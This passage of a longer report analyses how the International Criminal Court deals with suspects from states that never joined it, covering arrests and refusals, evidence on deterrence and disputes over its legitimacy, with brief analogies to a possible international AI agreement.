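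Malawi's policy on Bashir changed with its president, although its legal duty to arrest him stayed the same. Bingu wa Mutharika received Bashir in October 2011 and died the following April. His successor, Joyce Banda, was trying to win back foreign aid and refused to let Bashir attend an African Union summit that Malawi was due to host that July. The organisers moved the summit to Ethiopia, which is not a member of the court.

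Bashir lost power and was imprisoned in Khartoum in 2019, but Sudan has not surrendered him to the ICC. Its civilian ministers agreed in 2021 to hand him over. They shared power with generals who had served in Darfur, however, and the generals never approved the transfer. The generals seized full control that October. War broke out between rival forces in April 2023, and Bashir remains in the army's custody. Ahmed Harun, a former minister under an ICC warrant since 2007, left prison during the fighting, and ICC prosecutors were still asking the Security Council in 2025 to help secure his transfer.

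### One surrender from Darfur and two arrests from one prison

Abd-Al-Rahman, the militia leader known as Ali Kushayb, had also been under a warrant since 2007. The Sudanese government protected him for 13 years. After Bashir's fall, the new authorities began to talk about cooperating with the court, and in early 2020 he fled to the Central African Republic, a member of the court. He gave himself up there that June, and the country surrendered him. He later told the judges he had been in hiding and feared arrest by Sudan's new government. According to Akane, he was convicted in October 2025 on 27 counts, the first conviction to result from a Security Council referral.

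No police force had tracked him down. Once he lost his protectors in Khartoum, a cell in The Hague looked safer to him than staying where he was. The court could not have caused that loss, but its warrant gave him somewhere to go.

The two Libyan arrests are more closely comparable, because both men were accused of crimes at Mitiga prison in Tripoli and were travelling in the European Union. ICC judges issued a warrant for Osama Elmasry Njeem on 18 January 2025, and Italian police arrested him in Turin the next day. Two days later, a court in Rome ordered his release on procedural grounds. The Italian government flew him home on a state aircraft without telling the ICC (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

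Judges issued a sealed warrant for El Hishri on 10 July 2025, and German police arrested him on 16 July. Unlike Italy, Germany surrendered its suspect, on 1 December. The judges have scheduled his trial, the first to arise from the Libya referral, for 4 May 2027.

Germany and Italy had the same treaty duty but different interests in Libya. Italy depends on Libyan forces to stop migrants from crossing the Mediterranean, and critics believe this explains the release. Italy denies wrongdoing and, according to FIDH, argues that the affair has prompted a review of its law on cooperation with the ICC. A procedural error may explain the court's order, but it does not explain the state aircraft or the failure to tell the ICC.

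ICC judges issued a non-compliance finding against Italy on 17 October 2025 but put off deciding whether to refer it. Akane reported, without naming the states, that judges referred two findings to the Assembly over the following months, and one was probably Italy's.

Njeem lost his protection when the Tripoli government fell out with the militia that ran Mitiga prison, and in November 2025 Libyan authorities announced that they had arrested him for torture and killing. FIDH says the charges are reportedly very similar to those in the ICC's warrant. Libya has accepted the court's jurisdiction but has not surrendered him.

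### Putin in Mongolia and Tajikistan, Netanyahu in Hungary

In September 2024 Mongolia received Putin with a guard of honour, on his first visit to a member state since the court issued its warrant for him in 2023. Mongolia lies between Russia and China and buys about 95% of its fuel from them, mostly from Russia. Its government told the court that Putin had immunity as a head of state and that there were also practical obstacles to arresting him. On 24 October the judges found that Mongolia had not complied and referred it to the Assembly. Mongolia then asked to appeal, to suspend the proceedings and to disqualify some of the judges. The court had rejected all three requests by March 2025.

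The finding did not stop Tajikistan from hosting Putin for three days in October 2025, and the Assembly's president again sent a letter. Tajikistan has a large Russian military base and relies heavily on money its citizens earn in Russia. In March 2026 the judges referred a finding over a Putin visit to the Assembly. Akane did not name the country, but it was almost certainly Tajikistan, since Human Rights Watch had listed that visit as still awaiting a ruling. Putin returned to Tajikistan on 20 November 2026, and the country's notice of withdrawal from the court bears the same date, according to The Insider's *Tajikistan moves to withdraw from International Criminal Court after Putin's visit* (2026). The withdrawal takes effect only in November 2027, so Tajikistan still had a duty to arrest him when he landed.

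Hungary had less reason to fear Israel than Mongolia or Tajikistan had to fear Russia. Israel could not have cut off Hungary's fuel, and EU law committed Hungary to supporting the court. Orbán's government received Netanyahu because it sided with Israel and thought the warrant wrong. Other European members of the court also had doubts. In November 2024 France suggested that Netanyahu had immunity because Israel was not a member. Friedrich Merz, shortly before becoming Germany's chancellor, said there would be a way for Netanyahu to visit. Human Rights Watch noted that officials of several members, mostly European, had questioned whether their countries would make certain arrests or said outright that they would not. It also described other members' criticism of the failures to arrest in 2025 as "mild and inconsistent".

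Whether a state makes an arrest for the court can depend heavily on who the suspect is. Germany surrendered a Libyan prison official in the same year that its incoming chancellor offered to host Israel's prime minister, who is also wanted by the court.

### Duterte's arrest

On 11 March 2025, about six years after the Philippines left the court, Philippine police arrested Duterte at Manila's airport as he returned from Hong Kong. He was in the court's custody within 24 hours.

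The government said it was honouring a request passed on by Interpol, the international police organisation. FIDH cites reports that the justice department had planned the arrest well before the warrant arrived. It is doubtful that the Philippines still had a duty to cooperate under the Rome Statute. A former member must keep cooperating with investigations that began before it left, but judges authorised this one more than two years after the Philippines left. However, a Philippine law on international crimes allows the authorities to surrender a suspect to an international court.

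Philippine politics had changed more than the law had. Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., won the 2022 election with Duterte's daughter Sara as his running mate, and in early 2024 he said that the government would not lift a finger to help the ICC. The alliance then broke down, and in February 2025 the lower house of Congress, which Marcos's allies controlled, impeached Sara Duterte. Her father was arrested five weeks later. By then the government had good political reasons to want the leader of the rival camp out of the country.

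Duterte's trial on three counts of crimes against humanity was due to open on 30 November 2026. In May 2026 the court unsealed a warrant for Ronald dela Rosa, a senator who was Duterte's first national police chief. Judging by the tracker's custody figure, dela Rosa had not reached The Hague by mid-November.

### Whether suspects' travel is enough

Supporters of the court sometimes argue that it does not need every state to join. Its members include nearly all of Europe and most of Latin America, so a suspect who has avoided arrest for years may still be caught on a single trip to a member state.

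Some evidence supports the argument. European members have arrested and surrendered four people accused of atrocities elsewhere. Germany arrested El Hishri, and France arrested Mbarushimana. The other two were nationals of member states: Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician arrested in Belgium in 2008, and Patrice-Édouard Ngaïssona, a militia leader from the Central African Republic arrested in France in 2018. None of the four was serving in a government at the time, although Bemba was a senator. In each case the judges had issued a sealed warrant less than two weeks before the arrest, so the suspect had no reason to change plans.

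The record is much worse once a warrant is public. No member has ever tracked down, arrested and surrendered a national of a non-member state on a warrant that was already public. Abd-Al-Rahman is the only suspect from a non-member state in custody whose warrant was public beforehand, and he turned himself in.

Keeping a warrant secret does little against presidents and prime ministers. They travel by invitation, with their own aircraft and guards, and their hosts have decided before they land not to arrest them. They can also avoid member states and still conduct plenty of diplomacy, since the United States, Russia, China, India, Turkey, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia are all non-members. A public warrant does make some trips too risky. Putin stayed away from a summit in Johannesburg in August 2023, after months of argument in South Africa about whether it would have to arrest him. Missing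 the summit inconvenienced him but brought the court no closer to a trial.

A coalition of members can therefore arrest people who travel privately and lack their government's support. Under an AI agreement, these might be engineers or company executives who had broken the rules. The coalition would be much less likely to arrest officials carrying out the policy of a government that hasn't joined, and those are the people its members would most want to stop.

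### Loss of power and legal duty

No state has ever surrendered a serving head of state, head of government or minister to the ICC. Kenya's president, Uhuru Kenyatta, appeared in The Hague in 2014 in response to a summons, without being arrested. The prosecutor dropped the case two months later for lack of evidence and said Kenya's government had obstructed the investigation.

The suspects who were held in The Hague had usually lost a war, an election or a patron. Côte d'Ivoire was not yet a member of the court when it surrendered its former president, Laurent Gbagbo, in 2011, months after rival forces had captured him. Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese rebel commander, lost a fight within his own movement in 2013, fled to Rwanda and asked the American embassy to send him to the court. He was in The Hague within days, although neither Rwanda nor the United States was a member or had any duty to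 help.

So states without a clear duty have helped, while Chad, South Africa, Jordan, Mongolia, Hungary, Italy and others refused despite having one. Surrenders would be hard to predict from the treaty alone. Whether the suspect still had a government willing to protect them would be a much better predictor.

Even after a leader loses power, the new rulers must want a trial abroad. Sudan's generals did not. Côte d'Ivoire kept Gbagbo's wife, Simone, for trial at home. In Libya, the militia holding Muammar Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam refused to give him up and later released him, and gunmen killed him in February 2026. New governments may have good or bad reasons to prefer their own courts, and some fear what a defendant might say about them.

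The legal duty still gives a willing government a lawful way to detain a foreigner who has committed no crime on its soil, as Germany did with El Hishri. It also lets campaigners and judges embarrass an unwilling government, which is why Bashir had to leave Johannesburg in a hurry. But it has not been enough to make a government arrest someone it had invited.

The court can wait for politics to change, because its warrants do not expire and there is no time limit on prosecuting the crimes it tries. Abd-Al-Rahman's warrant was 13 years old when he surrendered, and his victims could still testify. Members of an AI agreement would be trying to prevent forbidden systems from being built, so an arrest made 13 years after a state that had not joined built one would come too late.

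## Whether prosecution deters leaders of non-member states

The ICC could prevent crimes without arresting many people if leaders feared it enough to hold back. In 2001, John Bolton, an American official, doubted that a "weak and distant court" could restrain the men most likely to commit crimes against humanity (quoted in Dancy 2024, *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention*). Political scientists have since used records of civilian deaths to test whether the court deters such crimes. Most of their findings concern member states. There is less evidence from non-members, and it is less encouraging.

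### Chance, cost and gain

*Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (Jo and Simmons 2016) distinguishes two kinds of deterrence, depending on which consequences keep someone from acting. Prosecutorial deterrence comes from fear of trial and official punishment, and social deterrence from fear of informal consequences, such as losing foreign aid, allies or support at home. The court can contribute to social deterrence without arresting anyone, because an accusation from its judges gives other people a reason to withdraw their support.

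In the simplest model, a threat deters an act when:

chance of punishment × cost of punishment > expected gain from the act

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president expects to gain 20 from shelling a rebel town and would lose 100 if tried in The Hague. The threat of trial deters the president only if he or she puts the chance of one above 20%. Given the court's record with serving leaders, the president might put it at 2%, for an expected loss of 2. Even at about 7%, the surrender rate for non-members' nationals, the expected loss would be only 7.

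The ICC controls the severity of punishment but not its likelihood. Doubling the sentence wouldn't help much, since a 2% chance of a penalty of 200 is still an expected penalty of only 4. Criminologists have reached a similar view about ordinary crime, where the likelihood of punishment seems to matter more than its severity.

Social penalties can matter even when they are less severe than a trial, because they are much more likely. If the president sees a 50% chance of a warrant, and a warrant would mean a loss of 10 from cancelled visits and nervous allies, that adds 5 to the expected loss of 2. The total of 7 is too low to prevent an attack worth 20, but it would prevent one worth 3.

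Something like this may have happened in the West Bank. Dancy cites Israel's foreign minister, who confirmed in 2019 that Netanyahu had held off demolishing Khan al-Ahmar, a Bedouin village, for fear of provoking the ICC's prosecutor. The prosecutor was already examining the territory where the village stood. Netanyahu gave up little by waiting. It is much harder to find a non-member's leader who gave up a war aim for the same reason.

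The deterrence model assumes that leaders weigh costs and benefits, and some may not. It also depends on what they believe about the court, so a leader who overestimates its power to arrest may show more restraint than its arrest record warrants. Sceptics include Cronin-Furman, whose *Managing expectations* (2013) argues, according to Jo and Simmons, that capture is too unlikely and punishment too mild for the threat to carry much weight. Jenks and Acquaviva likewise expect minimal general deterrence from international trials, which are few, slow and relatively lenient.

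### Killings of civilians

Jo and Simmons made the first systematic attempt to measure the deterrent effect. They studied 101 countries that had experienced a civil war since 1945, and 264 rebel groups, from 1989 to 2011. They counted the civilians each government or rebel group deliberately killed each year, using a dataset that includes only cases of at least 25 deaths. They used a statistical model for counts and controlled for regime type, whether a war was under way and how many civilians the other side was killing.

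Governments that had ratified the Rome Statute killed about 47% fewer civilians than the model predicted for similar governments that hadn't. This is a large effect of joining, but the 49 countries that had not ratified were the comparison group, so the result doesn't measure whether the court restrained them.

A second result could in principle apply to non-members. Jo and Simmons averaged the number of preliminary examinations, investigations and arrest warrants that the prosecutor had announced over the previous three years. One more action a year was associated with about 43% fewer killings by governments. But the average covers the court's work anywhere in the world, so every country has the same value in a given year, and any other worldwide change after the court opened could produce the same pattern. Jo and Simmons answer that battle deaths fell only slightly over the period, and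 that the result holds after controlling for the years since 2002. This makes a general decline in violence a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Jo and Simmons's findings suggest that social deterrence is weaker in states that never joined the court. Each additional human rights organisation was associated with three to six fewer killings by the government in countries that had ratified, but with almost no change in countries that hadn't. Similarly, governments that depended on foreign aid killed fewer civilians if they had joined the court, while aid made little difference among those that had not. Jo and Simmons suggest that ratification gives campaigners and donors a clear standard to hold a government to. A government that never accepted the standard is harder to embarrass. The two researchers also acknowledge that the court had little effect in Sudan and Libya, both non-members.

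The results for rebels were weaker, and they weakened further after Michael Broache, another political scientist, found duplicate entries in the data. In a correction to the article, Jo and Simmons (2017) reported that the court's actions were still associated with fewer killings by rebels, but the result was only marginally statistically significant. The corrected coefficient implies about 11% fewer deaths, down from 17%. Ratification was now associated with roughly 70% more killing by rebels, the opposite of what prosecutorial deterrence would predict. The findings for governments did not change.

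Appel's *In the Shadow of the International Criminal Court* (2018) argues that the court can restrain governments because they face damaging consequences throughout an investigation, well before any verdict. Appel found that governments that had ratified the court's statute had better human rights records than those that had not. The study usefully covers more abuses than mass killing alone, but it again provides little evidence about governments outside the court.

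Courtney Hillebrecht's 2016 study of Libya comes closest to a direct test of deterrence in a non-member state. Hillebrecht compared daily violence against civilians during the 2011 uprising with the timing of the court's actions. According to Just Security's *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars*, violence fell significantly after the court issued press releases, opened its investigation and requested warrants.

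NATO's bombing of Gaddafi's forces makes this result harder to interpret. It began in March 2011, three weeks after the Security Council's referral, so a commander who eased off that spring had airstrikes to fear as well as a trial. The effect may also have been brief. A lull of several days after an announcement would show up in daily data but could disappear in the yearly totals that Jo and Simmons used, which may be why they saw little effect in Libya. Gaddafi himself kept fighting after judges issued a warrant for him in June, until rebels captured and killed him in October.

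Dancy's own analysis is broader, covering all countries from 1989 to 2020 (5,409 country-years). It compares each country with its own record in other years. Ratification was associated with about 30 fewer civilian deaths a year, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. An ICC investigation was associated with 370 fewer deaths a year, about seven times the average annual deaths for a country in the sample. The analysis includes investigations in Sudan and Libya, but Dancy did not estimate the effect on non-members separately.

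Dancy also argues that courts prevent crimes mainly by condemning them, an effect Dancy calls expression and distinguishes from deterrence. More and longer prison sentences were associated with fewer killings in the convicted person's country, in the surrounding region and across the world. If this is right, courts could also help prevent crimes in states that never joined them, because condemnation can reach people over whom a court has no power. But the worldwide result is fragile. The model gives every country the same running totals of trials and sentences, and both totals only rise. It associates more trials with many more deaths and more sentences with many fewer, by similar amounts. Two measures that rise together can easily produce such offsetting results, even if neither has much effect.

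Other researchers disagree about who is deterred. Jo and Simmons found a stronger effect on governments than on rebels. According to Dancy and Just Security, Jacqueline McAllister's 2023 study of African civil wars found evidence of deterrence only among rebels, who had been more exposed to arrest. McAllister's result fits the simple model better. If it holds, the court may be less able to deter leaders of non-member states, since they command government forces. A 2023 study by Broache and Juhi Kore suggested that the court's interventions may even make sexual violence by government forces worse.

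### Longer wars and fewer exits

The threat of prosecution can affect whether leaders make peace as well as whether they commit crimes. For a leader who has already committed a crime, arrest may become likely once there is peace.

In *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?*, Prorok (2017) studied civil conflicts between governments and rebel groups in 48 countries from 2002 to 2013. When the ICC was actively involved and leaders faced little risk of punishment at home, the fighting was significantly less likely to end. The effect weakened as that risk rose. Leaders who expected their enemies to kill them worried less about imprisonment in The Hague, and a few even preferred it to the danger at home.

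In the Just Security essay, Prorok describes two ways this happens. First, leaders under threat of arrest avoid peace talks. Joseph Kony, the Ugandan rebel leader, stayed away from the signing of a peace agreement in 2008 because he feared arrest. Second, the court weakens offers of amnesty, since a government cannot promise that prosecutors in The Hague will respect them. JURIST's *Accountability Is Deferred Rather Than Delivered* (2026), an interview with the conflict scholar Johannes Langer, discusses the same problem in current peace talks, where a settlement may need the agreement of people accused of war crimes.

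Prorok's sample includes wars in non-member states, but most of the wars in which the court intervened were in member states. Sudan and Libya are the main exceptions. The logic applies to non-members too, because it requires only that a leader believe the court might later take them into custody.

In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Krcmaric (2018) found that before 1998, leaders who had presided over mass atrocities went into exile about as often as other leaders. Since then they have been about six times less likely to do so. The finding covers leaders of both member and non-member states, and Krcmaric's examples of rulers who clung to power include Gaddafi and Syria's Bashar al-Assad, both from states outside the court. The shift cannot be attributed to the ICC alone, because 1998 was the year of both the Rome Statute and the arrest of Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, by British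 police at Spain's request. Krcmaric treats both events as part of one change.

Krcmaric (2018) calls the result a "justice dilemma" in a summary of the research, *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*. If leaders who commit atrocities lose the chance of a comfortable exile, some leaders will avoid committing them, and those who commit them anyway will fight for longer. The exile data directly support the claim about longer fighting. The claim that some leaders will avoid atrocities is an inference from those data and needs separate evidence about atrocities.

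Jo and Simmons think the court's critics contradict themselves by calling it too weak to deter crimes yet strong enough to prolong wars. The earlier example shows how these could both be true, because the threat of a trial can discourage a leader from resigning more than it discourages the crime. The president put the chance of a trial at 2% while in office, which was too low to affect the decision to shell the town. Suppose that resigning would raise it to 30%. That 28-point increase could easily persuade the president to stay in office.

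Some leaders still escape into exile. Assad fled to Moscow in December 2024 when rebels took Damascus, six years after Krcmaric named him as a leader who preferred to hold on to power. Russia has no intention of handing him over. In a working paper, Kim (2024) describes rebel leaders who have committed atrocities seeking exile where they are less likely to be arrested. A leader with a powerful patron outside the court therefore has less reason to fear it, before or after committing a crime.

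### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Governments choose whether to join the ICC. According to earlier work that Jo and Simmons cite, those especially likely to join are peaceful democracies that expect no trouble from the court and governments emerging from civil war that want to show they have changed. Both might have killed fewer civilians than other governments even without the court. Dancy calculates that new internal conflicts began in 3.3% of members' country-years between 1998 and 2020 and in 6.1% of non-members'. This could mean that the court discourages war or that countries heading for war don't join.

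Jo and Simmons compared members with non-members that resembled them in measurable ways, and still found an association between ratification and fewer deaths. They concede that this method cannot account for unmeasured differences. For example, a new government might sincerely want to stop killing its citizens, which could lead to both ratification and fewer deaths.

The prosecutor's choice of cases can also make deterrence look stronger than it is, because investigations go where violence is worst, and extreme violence tends to subside whether or not a court intervenes. Dancy left Rwanda in 1994 out of the analysis for this reason. The UN set up its Rwanda tribunal just after the genocide, so including that year made international courts look enormously effective. A milder form of this bias may remain in the data. The killing in Darfur peaked in 2003 and 2004, and the ICC opened its investigation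 in June 2005, so comparing Sudan before and after that date would credit the court with a decline that had already begun.

The bias can also make the court look less effective than it is. If prosecutors step in as a war escalates, deaths may rise after they arrive for reasons unrelated to the court. Jo and Simmons had only eight investigated situations to study, and only Sudan and Libya had reached the court through the Security Council. NATO was bombing Libya, and two countries are too few for a reliable estimate of the court's effect on non-members.

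Case studies help show how prosecution might deter, but they can be read in several ways. Jo and Simmons report that M23, a Congolese rebel group, publicly promised to respect the laws of war after the court convicted another Congolese commander, Thomas Lubanga, in 2012. Broache, whose work Dancy summarises, found that atrocities and the recruitment of children increased around the time of that conviction, and that violence declined when Bosco Ntaganda surrendered in 2013. Dutton and Alleblas find in *Lessons from Kenya* that the court's power to deter in Kenya, a member state, varied with how far it had intervened and whom it was targeting.

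### After the warrants for Bashir, Putin and Netanyahu

Sudan's government reacted to the first warrant for Omar al-Bashir, in March 2009, by expelling 13 foreign aid organisations working in Darfur. It accused them of helping the court, which they denied. The warrant gave Bashir no apparent reason to treat civilians better, and it left some of them worse off.

ICC judges issued a warrant for Putin in March 2023 over the deportation of children from occupied Ukraine. The clearest change since then has been in where he travels. He stayed away from the Johannesburg summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and from its July 2025 summit in Brazil, which he joined by video. South Africa and Brazil are both members of the court. His adviser Yuri Ushakov gave the warrant as a reason for his absence from Brazil.

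Putin's other absences are harder to attribute to the warrant. He missed the G20 summit in Indonesia in November 2022, four months before the warrant, so he was already avoiding gatherings for other reasons. He also missed the September 2023 summit in India, which, like Indonesia, is not a member of the court. He has since visited China, Saudi Arabia and the United States, as well as two members of the court, Mongolia and Tajikistan.

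There is little sign that the warrant ended Russia's policy of deporting or forcibly moving Ukrainian children. Ukraine has identified more than 19,000 of these children, and only about a tenth had come home by the end of 2025. Qatar and other intermediaries negotiated many of the returns. The warrant drew attention to the children and may have made it easier to press Russia about them, but no one can say how many would have returned without it.

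In March and June 2024, ICC judges issued warrants for four senior Russian officials over strikes on Ukraine's power grid between October 2022 and March 2023. The warrants did not stop the strikes. Later in March 2024, after the first warrants, Russia launched what was then its largest attack of the war on Ukraine's energy system, and the strikes continued through the next two winters.

The November 2024 warrants for Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant allege, among other crimes, that they used starvation as a method of warfare, which Israel denies. More food entered Gaza during a truce that began in January 2025, but on 2 March Israel halted all deliveries of food, medicine and fuel. The conduct at issue in the warrants thus became more severe within four months of their publication. Israel did not resume deliveries until 19 May, and then only on a small scale. The UN-backed body that monitors hunger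 confirmed a famine in part of Gaza that August.

Netanyahu said he let some food back into Gaza because friendly American senators had told him they could not go on supporting Israel if pictures of mass starvation appeared. This is a kind of social deterrence, since he feared losing an ally's support, but that ally's government rejects the court. The United States also played a leading part in negotiating the truces of January and October 2025.

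Netanyahu's travel has changed less than Putin's. He has gone repeatedly to the United States and once to Hungary. His flight to New York in September 2025 took a longer route that avoided French and Spanish airspace, and observers widely attributed the detour to the warrant.

Lower-ranking Israelis had more reason to worry, because they travel privately. In January 2025 a judge in Brazil ordered an inquiry into an Israeli reservist on holiday there, and the reservist left the country. The Israeli army then restricted the publication of soldiers' names and faces. The case involved a national court, but it shows prosecutorial deterrence working on someone the police could arrest. The case appears to have changed what soldiers revealed about themselves more than what they did.

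These sequences are enough to reject the strong claim that a warrant will make a powerful non-member's leader stop. They can't show that the warrants had no effect, because we don't know what Russia and Israel would have done without them, and both governments were fighting wars whose course changed for many other reasons. Without the warrants, the strikes or the blockade might have been worse. It is also possible that the warrants hardened both leaders, who used them at home as proof of foreign hostility.

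The date of a warrant is also a poor dividing line, because the threat of prosecution began earlier. Ukraine first accepted the court's jurisdiction in 2014, eight years before the full-scale invasion, and the prosecutor opened an investigation in the Palestinian territories in March 2021. Russian and Israeli commanders therefore had reason to consider the court when these wars began. If the court restrained them from the start, comparing their conduct before and after the warrants would miss that effect.

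Such a comparison also cannot detect crimes that other leaders decided against after watching what happened to Putin and Netanyahu, because successful deterrence leaves little evidence. The Khan al-Ahmar case is known only because a minister chose to talk about it.

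## Whether a court without consent is accepted as legitimate

The ICC relies on governments and witnesses who could refuse to help it, so it matters whether they think it has the right to act. Political scientists call that belief descriptive legitimacy. Normative legitimacy is whether the court actually has that right. A court may be entitled to try a general even if most people in the general's country think otherwise. Moral and legal arguments bear on normative legitimacy, while surveys and governments' conduct are evidence only of what people believe or find convenient.

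### Consent and voice

Opponents of the court's reach say that no state should have its people judged under a treaty that state refused to join. The American government presses this objection hardest. It complains that the court exceeds its authority by claiming power over Americans and Israelis (Lewis, 2026, *Trump tells countries to quit ICC. Few follow his lead*). In July 2026 Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, warned that American marines and border agents could end up "at the mercy of foreign judges thousands of miles away" (DW, 2026, *Why the US is going after the International Criminal Court*).

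Part of the moral objection is that non-members have no vote in how the court is run, yet their nationals can stand trial there. Only members elect its judges and prosecutor, approve its budget and can amend its list of crimes. Steinberg (2024), in *Politics and Justice at the International Criminal Court*, argues that the negotiators in 1998 wrote one war crime with a single country in mind. International law already barred an occupying power from transferring its own civilians into occupied territory. At the suggestion of Lebanon and Syria, the negotiators extended the ban to "indirect" transfers, which could cover Israeli settlers who move by choice. Israel objected and was outvoted. The 2024 warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant do not rely on this offence, but its history shows why a government might distrust a criminal code that others wrote.

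Defenders of the court reply that anyone who acts on another state's territory answers to its law. Dannenbaum (2026), in *What does the Trump Administration Statement on Dismantling the ICC Really Mean?*, points out that the United States prosecutes foreigners who commit crimes on its territory, and so has no standing to deny other states the same power. On this view, the court protects the sovereignty of the state where the crime took place. The court must also defer to genuine national investigations, even if they end without charges, which protects non-members.

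This reply answers the complaint about authority better than the complaint about voice. A foreigner on trial in Texas has no vote there either, and few people think that makes the trial unjust. But a Texas court belongs to the community the crime harmed, while the ICC's judges answer to no single community.

The reply is stronger for Ukraine than for Palestine, whose statehood is disputed. Rubio's example of border agents does not fit the objection well, because they work mostly on American soil, where the court has no jurisdiction, as DW notes.

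### Investigations in Africa

Critics also accuse the court of choosing its targets unfairly. By 2011 it had investigations in seven countries, all of them African. Three of the governments had asked the court to investigate, and the Security Council had referred Sudan and Libya. The prosecutor opened only the Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire investigations on his own initiative, with the judges' permission.

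Steinberg calls the result a structural bias. The crimes the court prosecutes are more likely to occur in poor or weak member states than in European ones, and it could not reach comparable atrocities in non-members such as Syria because permanent members of the Security Council shielded those states. This explanation largely clears the prosecutor of picking suspects by continent, but it does not make the outcome fair in the eyes of people who think similar crimes deserve similar treatment.

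Fatou Bensouda, a Gambian lawyer who became prosecutor in 2012, opened or sought investigations outside Africa, in Georgia, Afghanistan, Bangladesh, the Philippines and the Palestinian territories. Several of these concerned nationals of non-members. Arrests have not kept pace with these investigations. In 2025 Rodrigo Duterte became the first suspect from outside Africa to enter the court's custody, and all 15 people it had convicted by mid-November 2026 were Africans. The court would still look selective if prosecutors charged the powerful and the weak alike but states surrendered mainly the weak.

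Prosecutors have also made choices that are hard to explain by jurisdiction. In Afghanistan, Bensouda's successor, Karim Khan, set aside alleged American crimes to concentrate on those of the Taliban and a branch of Islamic State. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Steinberg notes, several governments gave the prosecutor's office extra money and lent it staff for the investigation there, but victims of other wars had no such backing.

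### Warrants for Russians and warrants for Israelis

Governments have judged the court's reach over non-members differently depending on which non-members were affected. In March 2022 the US Senate adopted a resolution introduced by Lindsey Graham and co-sponsored by Rubio, who was then a senator. According to Dannenbaum, the resolution described the ICC as a tribunal that seeks to uphold the rule of law, noted that Ukraine had twice accepted its jurisdiction, and encouraged member states to ask it to investigate crimes by Russian forces. Russia, like the United States, was not a member. In July 2026 Rubio announced a campaign to dismantle the threat he believes the court poses to American sovereignty.

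Someone could defend both positions by arguing that Ukraine is a recognised state and Palestine is not. That argument would justify rejecting the warrants for Israelis, but not objecting to the investigation of American personnel in Afghanistan, a member of the court whose statehood nobody disputes.

President Joe Biden took a position similar to Rubio's, calling the warrant for Vladimir Putin justified in 2023 and the warrants for the Israelis outrageous in 2024. France supported the court in the case of Putin, also the leader of a non-member state, but later raised the question of Netanyahu's immunity.

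These governments are responsible for the double standard, since the court issued both sets of warrants under the same statute. The double standard still harms the court, which needs their help to make arrests and their support against its critics. It also gives the court's opponents an easy argument against claims of universal justice.

### African opposition

African governments were among the court's keenest early supporters. Dancy, Dutton and colleagues (2019), in *What Determines Perceptions of Bias toward the International Criminal Court?*, date the change in their attitude to March 2009, when judges issued the warrant for Omar al-Bashir. That year the African Union told its members not to help arrest him. It also sought amendments to let the UN General Assembly suspend cases and to give serving heads of state immunity. In early 2017, at Kenya's urging, it adopted a non-binding resolution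 for African members to leave the court together, though not all its members agreed.

Those with the most to fear from the court did much to spread the charge of bias. Bashir called it a colonial court. Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, whom the prosecutor accused of organising violence after Kenya's 2007 election, campaigned together against the court and won the presidency and deputy presidency in 2013. Their motives make the African Union's resolutions poor evidence of what Africans in general believed, though they do not show that the charge was wrong. Governments also did less than they threatened. Kenya's parliament voted to leave in 2013, but the government never gave notice. Of the African members that gave notice in 2016, only Burundi left.

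### Which members have left

The table shows every member that has announced its departure.

| State | Announced | Circumstances | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | October 2016 | Prosecutor examining violence by its government | Left in October 2017 |
| South Africa | October 2016 | Dispute over its failure to arrest Bashir | Still a member; cancelled its notice in 2017 after a court ruled it unlawful |
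| Gambia | October 2016 | President accused the court of bias against Africans | Still a member; a new government cancelled the notice in 2017 |
| Philippines | March 2018 | Prosecutor examining killings in Duterte's drug war | Left in March 2019 |
| Hungary | April 2025 | Government was hosting Netanyahu | Still a member; parliament cancelled the exit in May 2026 |
| Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger | September 2025 | Military governments that had moved closer to Russia | Niger reported to have left; the other two leaving |
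| Venezuela | July 2026 | Court investigating its security forces | Gave notice; exit due around July 2027 |
| Chad | July 2026 | American request to reconsider membership | Leaving |
| Naoero, formerly Nauru | September 2026 | President Donald Trump had just urged members to leave | Intends to leave |
| Tajikistan | November 2026 | Notice dated the day Putin visited | Gave notice; exit due in November 2027 |

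The military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger said in 2025 that they were leaving the court immediately, but the 12-month notice period still applied to them. Hungary was days from leaving when its parliament cancelled the withdrawal in late May 2026, as Ochoa records.

ICTJ's *ICC Body Urges Chad and Venezuela to Reverse Course on Withdrawal* (2026) calls the departures since 2025 the most serious wave in the court's history. The Assembly of States Parties urged Chad and Venezuela to stay and raise their grievances inside the Assembly, but it could do little else. After Naoero (Nauru) announced its withdrawal, the Assembly expressed regret, according to AFP's *ICC board regrets Nauru withdrawal* (2026).

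Departing governments usually accuse the court of bias. Venezuela complained of "geographical bias" against Latin America and Africa, according to Xinhua's *Venezuela announces withdrawal from International Criminal Court* (2026), and the three Sahel governments called the court an instrument of neocolonial repression. But when Burundi, the Philippines and Venezuela decided to leave, the court was examining or investigating their governments' conduct. Hungary, Chad and Tajikistan were not under investigation themselves but were accommodating a powerful friendly state that was not a member of the court.

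Withdrawals are therefore better evidence of rulers' interests than of whether people accept the court. Hungary and Gambia both changed course after a change of government, and public beliefs about international law probably had not shifted as quickly.

### What surveys have found

Dancy, Dutton and colleagues interviewed 507 Kenyans face to face in October and November 2015, in five regions, in districts where the violence after the 2007 election had been worst. Interviewers read out the statements that the ICC is biased against Africa and that it has no right to charge Kenyans with any crimes.

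About 34% of Kenyans surveyed agreed that the court was biased, and 46% disagreed. Only 24% agreed that it had no right to charge Kenyans, and 68% disagreed. Answers to the two statements were only weakly correlated (0.24), so many Kenyans treated the court's fairness and its authority as separate questions.

Ethnic loyalty strongly affected whether people thought the court was biased. Among the Kikuyu and Kalenjin, the communities of Kenyatta and Ruto, 53% thought it was, compared with 24% of everyone else. Yet 55% of the Kikuyu and Kalenjin respondents rejected the claim that the court had no right to charge Kenyans. People who had witnessed or suffered the violence were much less likely to think the court biased, even if they were Kikuyu or Kalenjin.

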